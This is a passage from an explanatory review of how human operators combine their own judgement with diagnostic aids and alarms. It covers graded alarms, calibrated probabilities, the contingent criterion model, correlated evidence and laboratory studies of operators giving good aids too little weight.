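The factory could keep its present cutoff for an amber light and add a stricter one for red, which only 0.5% of sound discs would reach. The 585 alarms per 10,000 discs would then divide into about 113 red lights and 472 amber ones. A little over half the red lights would be for faulty discs, compared with about one in 18 of the amber ones. The inspector who thinks a miss is as bad as four false alarms could then act on red and ignore amber.

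Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988) and tested a four-level version on people who were also doing a tracking task, a laboratory substitute for steering. When the tracking was difficult, participants responded to the monitored events more accurately with graded alarms than with a two-level alarm, and their tracking was no better or worse. The experiment had only four participants, so its results are preliminary.

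In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), 60 participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and they decided which containers to repair. Alerts from the two-level system were right 43% of the time. The three-level system raised the same number of alerts but divided them into red alarms, right 88% of the time, and amber warnings, right 29% of the time.

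Among participants who could not check a container themselves, those with the two-level system acted on about 70% of its alarms. Those with the three-level system acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. Other participants could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. For them, the three-level system did not reduce wrong decisions further, but those who had it still did better at ordering chemicals, probably because they skipped the check for most red alarms.

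Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit. In each of their two experiments, 12 student pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. A two-level alert marked predicted conflicts, and a three-level alert added a middle level for aircraft near the boundary between a conflict and a safe pass. The added level did not help the pilots detect conflicts. In the first experiment it increased their tracking error by about 7%, and in the second it made detection less accurate when the tracking was difficult. In a dissertation with four experiments on this kind of display, Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower cutoff.

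The two sets of results may be compatible. The pilots could see the traffic for themselves, and in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, graded alarms improved decisions about containers only when participants had no other evidence. The pilots' two-level alert was also right more often (78% of its alerts in the first experiment), which left less to gain from sorting them.

Another possible explanation for the benefit is that the two-level alarm's cutoff was far too low for the scoring in the chemical plant. Participants lost two points for repairing a sound container and two for leaving a faulty one, so a repair made sense only if the container was more likely faulty than not. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The two-level alarm flagged 68, of which only about 29 (43%) were faulty. A participant who repaired all 68 would have made about 40 mistakes, while one who ignored the alarm would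 have made 30. Acting on red and ignoring amber would have reduced the number to about 18, but a two-level alarm with a suitably strict cutoff would have done equally well.

A follow-up experiment with 44 students, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), had similar results. Participants made fewer wrong decisions with three alarm levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not fall significantly. With four levels, participants typically acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow warnings. They treated yellow much like green, so the four-level system resembled a strict two-level one.

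Zirk and colleagues then directly compared a strict two-level alarm with a lenient one and with three-level and four-level systems. Participants with the strict alarm followed it consistently and missed fewer faults than any other group, even though the alarm missed more faults than the other systems did. They were also the best at telling faulty containers from sound ones. Participants with the four-level system did this better than those with the lenient alarm, but the three-level system brought no significant improvement.

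These results don't justify strict cutoffs everywhere. The participants lost as much for a needless repair as for a missed fault, and almost a third of the containers were faulty. If a miss could kill someone, the lenient cutoff might be the right one, and a graded alarm would at least show the operator the weak evidence and mark it as weak.

### Displaying a probability

An aid can also display a probability for each case instead of a level, such as a 12% chance that a disc is cracked. The inspector can then apply a personal cutoff. An inspector who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms should reject any disc with a probability above about 5%, while one who thinks a miss is as bad as four false alarms should reject those above 20%. This works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 12% of the discs labelled "12%" are cracked.

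A display calibrated at one base rate may not be calibrated at another. Suppose engineers calibrate it on a collection in which half the discs are cracked. A label of 90% then means that a cracked disc is nine times as likely as a sound one to produce the evidence. On a line where 1% of discs are cracked, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. The designer can correct every label this way, but must know the new base rate.

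People may also fail to make good use of the extra information. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from a 93% reliable aid. Along with its verdict, the aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In another experiment, the aid expressed its confidence in words, with or without a graphic. Participants did about equally well with all these formats, and fell well short of the statistical ideal. In three experiments reported in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, participants with a 93% reliable aid also performed similarly whether it gave two-way or graded verdicts.

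When an aid is right so often, a better display may not help much. It could help more on the 1% line, where the same red light comes on for discs with a 2% chance of being cracked and for discs that are almost certainly cracked.

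## How should an operator combine the aid's diagnosis with other evidence?

An inspector who can examine the disc as well as see the aid's coloured light can do better than just following or ignoring the light, by requiring less evidence of a crack when it is red and more when it is green. Robinson and Sorkin set this out in *A contingent criterion model of computer assisted detection* (1985). The "criterion" is the operator's cutoff, which is "contingent" because it depends on the aid's report. Bartlett and McCarley describe the model as the usual account of how people work with yes-or-no aids. Kinchla, Townsend and colleagues, in *Influence of Correlated Visual Cues on Auditory Signal Detection*, had already applied a similar idea to people listening for a sound with the help of unreliable visual cues. In their model, listeners developed a separate bias for each cue, but the cues didn't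 improve their hearing.

In the contingent criterion model, the aid goes first. It compares its evidence with its own cutoff and shows red or green. By Bayes' rule, the colour changes the odds that the disc is cracked, and these new odds replace the base rate in the rule for the best cutoff. The inspector then examines the disc and compares what they see with the cutoff for that colour. If U is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, Meyer and Kuchar give the two cutoffs as

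best β after an alarm = U × [1 − P(signal | alarm)] / P(signal | alarm)

best β after silence = U × [1 − P(signal | silence)] / P(signal | silence)

An alarm makes a signal more probable, so β falls and the operator needs less evidence to report one. Silence has the opposite effect. An ideal inspector who examined the disc before looking at the light would reach the same decisions, because the order in which the evidence is combined doesn't change the odds.

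### A worked example

Meyer and Kuchar illustrate the model with an operator and an aid that each have a d′ of 1. In factory terms, suppose half the discs are cracked and rejecting a sound disc costs half as much as accepting a cracked one. Meyer and Kuchar put zero on the evidence scale halfway between the two bell curves, so the curves centre on −0.5 and +0.5. On this scale, the natural logarithm of β equals the cutoff times d′.

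Without the aid, the inspector's best β is 0.5, which puts the cutoff at −0.69. This cutoff is lenient because misses are worse than false alarms.

The aid's cutoff is −0.3, so it shows red for 78.8% of cracked discs and 42.1% of sound ones. A red light raises the probability of a crack from 50% to 65.2%. The best β is then 0.5 × 34.8/65.2, or 0.27, so the inspector's cutoff falls to −1.32. A green light lowers the probability to 26.8%. The best β is then 0.5 × 73.2/26.8, or 1.37, so the cutoff rises to +0.31.

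We can now work out what the inspector does with these cutoffs. When the light is red, the inspector rejects 96.6% of cracked discs and 79.4% of sound ones. When it is green, the figures are 57.4% and 20.8%. Weighting them by how often each colour appears gives

hit rate = 0.788 × 0.966 + 0.212 × 0.574 = 0.883

false-alarm rate = 0.421 × 0.794 + 0.579 × 0.208 = 0.455

The inspector alone would have had a hit rate of 88.4% and a false-alarm rate of 57.6%. The aid therefore hardly changes the hit rate but saves about one sound disc in eight from rejection. The table gives the results for 1,000 discs, counting one unit of cost for each sound disc rejected and two for each cracked disc accepted.

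| Who decides | Cracked discs rejected | Cracked discs accepted | Sound discs rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 442 | 58 | 288 | 404 |
| Aid alone | 394 | 106 | 210 | 422 |
| Inspector with aid | 441 | 59 | 227 | 345 |

An inspector who uses the aid perfectly still overrules it often, and many of those decisions are mistakes. Over the 1,000 discs, this inspector accepts about 57 with a red light, 14 of which are cracked, and rejects about 121 with a green light, half of which are sound. A manager who reviewed these 178 decisions would find about 74 mistakes and might tell the inspector to follow the light, which would raise the total cost from 345 to 422.

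The gap between the two values of ln β, 1.63 here, depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, not on the costs or the inspector's ability. The gap between the cutoffs on the evidence scale shrinks as the inspector's own evidence improves. With a d′ of 2 instead of 1, the cutoffs would be −0.66 and +0.16, and the inspector would accept 63% rather than 21% of the sound discs that had a red light. Douer and Meyer show that the weight on the aid falls towards zero as the operator's sensitivity rises.

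### How much can the pair gain?

We can compare the pair with either member alone by treating the operator and aid as one detector and calculating its d′ from their joint hit and false-alarm rates. This d′ is the pair's *effective sensitivity*. In the worked example it is z(0.883) − z(0.455), or 1.30, compared with 1 for each member.

The pair would do better still if the aid displayed its full score instead of a colour. The inspector could then add the two scores, weighting each by the sensitivity of its source. For the weighted total, the centres of the two curves are d′H² + d′A² apart, where H stands for the human and A for the aid, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the ceiling:

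highest possible d′ = √(d′H² + d′A²)

For two detectors with a d′ of 1, the ceiling is 1.41. A red or green light loses some of the information in the score, so the pair falls short of this. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best results with a two-colour aid by trying different cutoffs for the aid and adjusting the operator's cutoffs to match. They found that a simple formula comes close:

d′ of the pair ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 d′H d′A)

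The table shows the results for an operator with a d′ of 1.

| Aid's d′ | Ceiling with full scores | Best with a two-colour light | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 2.10 |

The approximation fails for very weak aids. If the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the operator's, the formula gives the pair a lower d′ than the operator alone. That can't be right for an operator who uses the aid well, since they could always ignore it.

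The gain is greatest when the operator and the aid are about equally good. If signals and noise are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, an operator with a d′ of 1 is right in 691 of 1,000 cases. Adding an aid with a d′ of 1 raises this to about 742. An aid with a d′ of 2 would be right in 841 cases alone, and the operator's help would raise this to about 848.

These figures also depend on the aid having a sensible cutoff. With a cutoff of −2, the aid in the worked example would show red for 96% of discs, and the pair's effective sensitivity would be only 1.07. Wickens and Colcombe cite a stronger result from Sorkin and Woods, who showed in 1985 that the pair may outperform the operator alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Even a poor aid can't worsen an ideal operator's performance, so this result must involve the limits of real operators, such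 as the attention they lose to frequent alarms.

Simpler rules can work well for equal partners but not for unequal ones. Suppose the inspector and the aid each judge the disc separately, with cutoffs at zero, and the inspector rejects it if either judgement is "cracked". With a d′ of 1 each, the pair reaches 1.25, close to the best possible 1.30. If the aid's d′ is 2, however, the pair reaches only 1.86, which is worse than the aid alone. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree doesn't help equal partners and gives the unequal pair 1.45. Always deferring to the better detector gives the unequal pair 2, but the operator has to know which one is better.

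### Giving the aid the wrong weight

An operator needs to know how good the aid is to choose the right cutoffs. Suppose an inspector with a d′ of 1 uses two aids, with d′ values of 0.5 and 2. Signals and noise are equally common, both errors are equally serious, and each aid has its cutoff at zero. The inspector should move their own cutoff up or down, depending on the aid's diagnosis, by 0.4 for the weak aid and 1.67 for the strong one. If the inspector confuses the two aids, they will move it by 1.67 for the weak aid and only 0.4 for the strong one.

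| Aid | Inspector alone | Aid alone | Pair with the right cutoffs | Pair with the other aid's cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0.5 | 69% correct | 60% | 71% | 64% |
| d′ = 2 | 69% correct | 84% | 85% | 77% |

In both cases the pair does worse than its better member. The inspector abandons sound judgements when the weak aid disagrees, and overrules the strong aid's correct reports because of weaker evidence. The loss from this confusion is several times the gain that the right cutoffs could have brought.

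Meyer and Kuchar describe such mistakes with the ratio of the gap between the operator's two values of ln β to the best gap. A ratio of 1 means the operator gives the aid the weight it deserves. At 0 the operator ignores the aid, and at very high values the operator always obeys it. With the strong aid, the inspector needs a ratio of at least about 0.7 for the pair to match the aid alone. Too high a ratio does little harm because it only brings the pair closer to the aid's performance. With the weak aid, only too high a ratio hurts performance.

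There is much more room for error when the operator and the aid are equally sensitive. If both have a d′ of 1, a ratio of 0.5 still gives an effective sensitivity of 1.23, and a ratio of 2 gives 1.17. A designer unsure how much operators will trust an aid therefore takes the greatest risk when the aid is much better or much worse than the operators. Experiments suggest that operators usually move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern that *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes as "sluggish".

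Some departures from the model may be reasonable. Meyer and Kuchar assume that operators bear the same costs as the organisation, and that these costs don't depend on what the aid reported. In practice, an inspector may get more blame for accepting a cracked disc after a red light than after a green one, and so has a personal reason to give red lights more weight than the model prescribes. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that an alarm doesn't change the quality of the operator's own evidence, but they mention an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto that suggested it might. People may look more carefully after an alarm, which would raise their d′ as well as move their cutoff.

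### When the operator and the aid share evidence

The calculations so far also assume that the operator's and the aid's errors are independent. Among sound discs, for example, those that look cracked to the inspector must be no more likely than the others to get a red light. Meyer and Kuchar acknowledge that the operator and the aid will often have correlated information, which makes the aid less useful. In *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, Sorkin and Dai (1993) showed that the best performance of a group of detectors depends on the correlation among their observations.

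In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), people watched a system for faults while also doing a tracking task. They and an automatic alarm monitored information that was independent, partly shared or fully dependent. The combined sensitivity of person and alarm fell as their information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought were probably closer to real life.

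Agreement between an operator and an aid can be much stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If only one has assessed the patient, a flag means a 6.5% probability of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if both always react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%.

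In most cases, the operator and the aid share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose an inspector and a classifier are equally good and, starting from even odds, each puts the probability of a crack at 80%. The combined probability is 94% if their evidence is independent and still 80% if it is identical. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the right weights for partly shared evidence. When the two are equally good, each one's log-likelihood ratio gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the share of the aid's clues that the operator already has. With half the clues shared, each weight is two-thirds, and the combined probability is about 86%. Overlap also lowers the pair's highest possible sensitivity, from 1.41 times one member's when no clues are shared to 1.15 times when half are.

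*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. The inspector who arrives at 94% when half the clues are shared has counted those clues twice. Amin and colleagues describe the effect of an aid on a person who may make such mistakes as

improvement from the aid = value of its information − penalty for misusing it

The value of the information is how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by adding the aid's report to what the operator already knows. An accurate aid can therefore have little value for an expert who works from the same evidence. The penalty is the distance between the ideal decision and the one the operator makes. The equation is exact for some common measures of error, including squared error.

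Suppose an inspector has to estimate the depth of a crack from 20 equally informative clues, and a program makes its own estimate from 10, of which the inspector already has seven. The inspector's average squared error is 1 before seeing any clues and 0.5 with all 20. In Amin and colleagues' model, an ideal inspector who also receives the program's estimate can reduce the error by a further 0.014, to 0.486. An inspector who treats the program's estimate as independent gives each of the seven shared clues twice the weight of any other, which raises the error to 0.512, worse than without the program. That is 0.026 above the ideal inspector's error, a gap nearly twice as large as the 0.014 reduction the program's estimate made possible.

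In this model, even a weak aid helps an operator who neglects correlation, as long as the operator already has less than half of the aid's clues. If the operator has more than half, a weak aid does harm and only a stronger one helps. With an overlap of 70%, the program in the example would need more than 16 clues before its estimate helped the inspector.

Kong and colleagues, who are the same research team, found a similar threshold for yes-or-no decisions. An operator who neglects correlation but otherwise trusts the aid fully does worse with it than alone if the overlap λ is above one-half and

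d′A² < (2λ − 1) × d′H²

Counting evidence twice does little harm, though, when signals and noise are equally common and both errors are equally bad, because it usually makes the operator too confident without changing which answer looks more likely. By Kong and colleagues' formula for accuracy, the worst case for an operator with a d′ of 1 is an aid with a d′ of 0.58 that has no clues of its own. The pair's effective sensitivity is then 0.94, and the share of correct decisions falls from 69% to 68%.

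Overconfidence matters more when the condition is rare or one kind of error is worse than the other, because the decision then depends on how strong the evidence is. A doctor who treats whenever disease is more likely than not would treat the patient with two flags based on the same shadow, believing the probability of disease is 83% when it is 6.5%.

It is uncertain how often people work with this much overlap. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap from data on people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. It was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, far below one-half. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%. A radiologist and a classifier that examine the same image may have much more overlap.

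Giving an aid less weight than it seems to deserve offers some protection. If an operator who neglects correlation also halves the weight on the aid's report, a weak aid does harm only when the overlap exceeds 75%. But the same discount wastes information when a good aid has new evidence. Reducing the overlap is a better remedy, and both papers recommend training software to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. An operator can also reduce the overlap by spending more time on evidence the aid can't access.

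### When the operator knows something the aid does not

Amin and colleagues give real-time physical observations as an example of information that a program may be unable to access. An operator can use such knowledge in Meyer and Kuchar's formula, but it has to go in the right place. Written out with the base rate p, the formula is

best β after an alarm = U × [(1 − p) / p] × (aid's false-alarm rate / aid's hit rate)

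A patient's history usually belongs in the base rate. Suppose a program checks scans for a disease that affects 1% of patients, and has the brake-disc classifier's hit and false-alarm rates (90% and 5%), so a flag again means a 15% chance of disease. Now suppose a doctor knows that the patient's family history, which the program has no record of, raises the risk to 10%. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, a flag then means a 67% chance of disease. Without a flag, the chance is about 1 in 86 instead of 1 in 940, which may be high enough to justify another test.

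If the program had already used the family history, raising the base rate would count it twice, so the doctor has to know what information the program used. A patient's history can also make the aid less reliable. For example, scar tissue from an earlier operation may look like a tumour. If the program flags 20% of healthy patients with such scars instead of 5%, a flagged patient whose risk was 10% before the flag has a 33% chance of disease instead of 67%.

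A known sensor fault changes the aid's hit and false-alarm rates but not the base rate. Suppose dust on the camera lens makes the brake-disc classifier show red for 40% of sound discs, while it still catches 90% of cracked ones. On the line where 1% of discs are cracked, the chance of a crack after a red light falls from 15% to 2.2%, so the inspector should lower the cutoff only very slightly in response to red. A green light loses much less of its diagnostic value. The chance of a crack after green rises only from about 1 in 940 to about 1 in 600, because a cracked disc still rarely gets a green light. If the camera has failed completely and the light stays green whatever passes under it, the light gives no information about the disc, and the inspector should return to the cutoff for working alone.

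An inspector who only suspects a fault can average the false-alarm rates with and without it, weighted by how likely each case is. If there is a 20% chance that the lens is dusty, the average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. A red light then means about a 7% chance of a crack. A run of red lights on discs that look sound would make dust more likely, so the inspector should give the next red light even less weight.

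## How well do operators combine the two in experiments?

People usually do better with a good diagnostic aid than without one, but in many laboratory experiments they do worse than if they had always followed it. Researchers call this *disuse*, giving an aid's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. To measure it, an experimenter has to know how well the aid and each participant perform alone, and how well an ideal combination of the two would perform.

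### Orange dots and blue dots

Bartlett and McCarley built a task that meets these conditions at Flinders University in South Australia. They asked participants to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into an orange strain and a blue one. Each sample was a square image of 256 by 256 dots. In an orange sample, each dot had a 52% chance of being orange and a 48% chance of being blue, and in a blue sample these chances were reversed. Participants pressed a key for the colour they thought was more common and then learned whether they were right.

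For each sample, the computer generated the aid's verdict by drawing a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for orange samples and −1.5 for blue ones. The aid reported "orange" if the number was above zero, which gave it a d′ of 3 and an accuracy of 93%. Because the aid didn't analyse the image, its errors were independent of the participants' errors, which is an assumption of the formulas for combining two detectors. Participants knew the 93% figure, saw the aid's verdict for a second before the image appeared, and were free to disagree with it.

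In the first and third experiments, the aid also displayed the size of the number, for example "Orange 2.14". In the third, participants also gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one. After practising, participants judged 100 samples alone and 100 with the aid. Each experiment had 36 participants, not counting five whom Bartlett and McCarley left out because they could barely do the task alone.

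| Experiment | What the aid displayed | d′ alone | d′ with the aid | Average gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour and strength | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Colour only | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Colour and strength, with points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.58 |

(The d′ values come from the group's average hit and false-alarm rates, while the gains are averages over individuals, so the columns don't match exactly.)

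In all three experiments, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always followed the aid.

Displaying the strength of the evidence as a number made no measurable difference, although the number was very informative. The aid had a 99.8% chance of being right when the number was 2.14, but only about a 65% chance when it was 0.2. Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Bartlett and McCarley point out that even a crude rule would have helped, such as accepting the aid's verdict when the number was high and overruling it otherwise. They suggest that participants may have ignored the numbers to save effort.

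### The benchmark strategies

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven strategies that two decision-makers might use to combine their judgements. The third column of the table shows what each strategy would achieve for an operator with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3. The last column shows how far each strategy's predicted d′ was above or below what participants achieved, averaged over the three experiments.

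| Strategy | What the operator does | d′ of the pair | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the two scores, weighting each by its source's d′ | 3.6 | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Adds the two scores with equal weights | 3.5 | +0.92 |
| Best cutoffs | Shifts their own cutoff by the ideal amount after each verdict | 3.3 | +0.69 |
| Either one | Answers "orange" if they or the aid would | 3.1 | +0.46 |
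| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the better of the two | 3.0 | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Accepts the aid's verdict 93% of the time and otherwise uses their own | 2.9 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Tosses a coin whenever the two disagree | 2.4 | −0.27 |

Participants performed at a level between the two least efficient strategies. Probability matching is named after a habit seen in guessing games. If a light comes on at the left 70% of the time, many players guess left about 70% of the time, although they would win more often by always guessing left. Someone using this strategy with a 93% reliable aid would accept the aid's diagnosis on 93% of trials.

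Uniform weighting does almost as well as optimal weighting, so participants could have come close to optimal performance without knowing the exact weights. The optimal strategy demands a lot of participants, including knowledge of their own evidence and the aid's, but they also performed worse than much easier strategies would have.

Although participants' d′ was close to that of probability matching, they may not have used that strategy, because their cutoffs moved much less than it implies. On a scale with zero midway between the two bell curves, Bartlett and McCarley estimated an average cutoff of −0.54 after the aid reported orange and +0.60 after it reported blue. The best cutoffs would have been −1.19 and +1.19. Participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, roughly as if the aid were right 78% of the time instead of 93%.

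Bartlett and McCarley still recommend that designers use probability matching as a rule of thumb for estimating a pair's performance from each member's d′. Their own data suggest that this estimate will be slightly too high.

### Knives and faces

It may be even more optimistic for tasks closer to real work. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of passengers' bags, again with a 93% reliable aid. Three experiments varied when the aid gave its verdict, how certain participants could be about the target, and how often a knife was present. None of this changed the results much. Performance was closest to the coin-flip strategy, which is further from optimal than in the dot task. One possible reason is that searchers who haven't found a knife may not know whether the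 bag is safe or their search was poor, which makes it hard to judge how much to trust their own result.

Face matching provides another test, because software is now better at it than most people. Passport officers must decide whether a traveller matches a photograph, and people often get this wrong with unfamiliar faces. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with UK adults recruited online. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 either alone or after seeing a system's verdict. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person.

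The system was simulated, but in four of the five experiments it made its mistakes on the pairs that were hardest for a real recognition network. One version was right 97.6% of the time, misjudging two of the 84 pairs. Others were right 92.9% and 90.5% of the time, misjudging six and eight pairs.

Participants did much better with these accurate systems than they had alone, but consistently worse than the systems did by themselves. To improve on the 97.6% system, a participant would have had to correct more mistakes than they introduced, and the system made only two.

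In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock gave people a better opportunity to contribute by having one version of the system make its eight mistakes on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly. Someone who relied on their own judgment for those eight pairs would typically have corrected seven. But participants often let the mistakes stand, and they overruled many correct verdicts. They could see when they disagreed with the system but could not reliably tell when it was wrong.

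Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed these data and found that participants again came closest to the least efficient strategies.

### Better aids, larger losses

Operators come closest to the best possible performance when their aid is poor. The last study in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* repeated the dot task with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Participants performed better with the two more reliable aids, but they were near the optimum with the 60% aid and fell further below it as the aid improved.

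A verdict that is right 60% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, so the best strategy is to give it almost no weight. People who tend to give aids too little weight therefore come close to the best strategy when the aid is this inaccurate. The table shows this for an operator who has a d′ of 2 and is right 84.1% of the time when working alone.

| Aid alone | Operator ignores the aid | Operator shifts cutoffs half as far as ideal | Operator uses the best cutoffs |
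|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct | 84.1% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| 85% correct | 84.1% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| 96% correct | 84.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

Ignoring the aid lowers accuracy by half a percentage point with the 60% aid and by 12.5 points with the 96% aid. The operator who shifts halfway loses almost nothing with the 60% aid, but does worse with the 96% aid than that aid does alone. High efficiency with a poor aid therefore does not show that people have used it skilfully.

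The newest test, reported in *Leaving money on the table* (2025), varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Each of the 127 participants worked at one level of difficulty with an aid of one level of reliability. Performance with the aid was below the optimum throughout, and furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The loss in accuracy was substantial. The online supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, derives the optimum from each person's unaided d′ and the information a yes-or-no verdict can provide, so the comparison doesn't penalise people for not using information the aid never gave them.

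The paper attributes the pattern to operators not relying more on the aid when it is better or the task is harder. The best shift in an operator's cutoff is inversely proportional to their own d′, so someone with weak evidence has to move it a long way. Suppose three operators use a 93% reliable aid, and each moves their cutoff by 0.6 after every verdict, about as far as participants did in the dot task.

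| Operator's d′ | Correct alone | Best shift | Correct with a shift of 0.6 | Correct with the best shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 2.64 | 83.7% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 1.32 | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0.88 | 97.1% | 97.4% |

With the same habit, the weakest operator loses nearly ten percentage points and the strongest only 0.3. Unfortunately, designers are most likely to add an aid where people find the task hard, and they want it to be as reliable as possible.

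### Why do operators underuse a good aid?

One explanation is that operators move their cutoffs too little in response to the aid, which need not mean that they distrust machines. Bartlett and McCarley note that people also move their cutoffs too little when experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs. Someone who underreacts to being told that most samples today are orange could, for the same reason, underreact when an aid classifies a sample as orange.

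Operators may instead let the aid decide on some trials and decide for themselves on the rest, without weighing the two judgements. Researchers call this *discrete deference*, which includes coin flip and probability matching as special cases. Kneeland and Houpt's *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?* cites earlier research suggesting that people may rely solely on an aid even when they have other information.

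The two explanations differ on when an operator will overrule the aid. Suppose the aid in the dot task reports blue, but the operator, whose d′ is 2, thinks the sample looks orange. The chance that the sample is orange is only 12% if that impression is weak (0.3 on the evidence scale), but 59% if it is strong (1.5). An operator with a cutoff of 0.6 follows the aid in the first case and overrules it in the second. One who defers on half of all trials is equally likely to overrule the aid however strong the impression is, and so often does so when the impression is probably wrong.

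Bartlett and McCarley fitted both models to their data and scored them on closeness of fit, with a penalty for complexity. The two were almost equal (2,375 for shifting cutoffs and 2,374 for discrete deference, where lower is better), while best decides did much worse, at 2,652. But discrete deference fitted this well only on the assumption that participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly between never and always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people would vary so widely, and tentatively preferred the explanation that participants shift their cutoffs too little.

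*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a later paper McCarley co-wrote, reports experiments that complicated that conclusion. Participants judged from numerical readings whether a signal was present, and the readings were harder to tell apart for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture, in which a person chooses at random on each trial between shifting a cutoff and deferring to the aid outright. A mixture can also fit data produced by either strategy alone, so its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful distinctive prediction would be. Still, people's attention plausibly varies, and someone who weighs the evidence on one trial may just press the suggested key on the next.

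Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, studied the same question with a computational model of people watching for conflicts between aircraft. Compared with people who had no aid, participants were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The aid could produce this result either by acting as an advisor or by triggering the response more directly. Error counts alone can't distinguish these influences, so researchers also need models of the decision process, such as Loft's, that can.

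Operators may also misjudge their own accuracy. An operator who thinks they are as good as the aid has no reason to give it priority. Carragher and Hancock cite several studies in which people had only moderate insight into how good they were at identifying faces. Such misjudgment could account for much of the disuse in face matching, where ability varies widely.

Overconfidence explains the results of the dot task less well. To justify moving their cutoffs only half as far as they should have, participants would have had to believe that their d′ was about twice its true value, a level at which they would be right about 98% of the time without help. The feedback after every trial contradicted this, and they knew the aid's accuracy from the instructions. They could have known that the aid was better than they were without working out how much to change their answers.

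*Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement* suggests that the design of the aid can help with this. Participants identified signals from several readings when some kinds of signal were more common than others, so the best cutoffs were biased ones. An aid that optimally combined the readings with the base rate moved participants' cutoffs towards the optimum and helped them integrate readings that changed over time. This is consistent with the evidence of disuse, because a person can move towards the optimum without reaching it. But it suggests that an aid may be especially useful when it does a calculation that people find difficult.

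### What changes with practice

Most of these results are averages over a single session, during which people may change their approach. Schuler and Yang followed 41 students through 100 ten-second trials with a simulated surveillance drone. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and reported any person who appeared in a set of four photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". About 70% of its "danger" calls and 84% of its "safe" calls were right, but the students had to learn this from experience.

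*Compliance* means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and *reliance* means assuming all is well when the aid is silent. Schuler and Yang counted only "blind" cases, in which the student responded without checking the photographs. Blind compliance rose from 29% in the first 25 trials to 54% in the last 25, and blind reliance rose from 44% to 65%.

These averages were approaching the aid's own accuracy, as they would if the students were matching probabilities, but few individuals did so. By the last quarter, 16 students were blindly complying with more than 90% of alarms, 15 with fewer than 10%, and only ten were in between. When the aid was silent, the number who almost always relied on it rose from eight to 20, while six almost never did.

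This spread makes discrete deference look less implausible than Bartlett and McCarley thought, since people in the same experiment can settle at opposite extremes. But students in the drone task could find out whether the alarm was right by looking at the photographs, while people in the dot task couldn't be certain however closely they looked.

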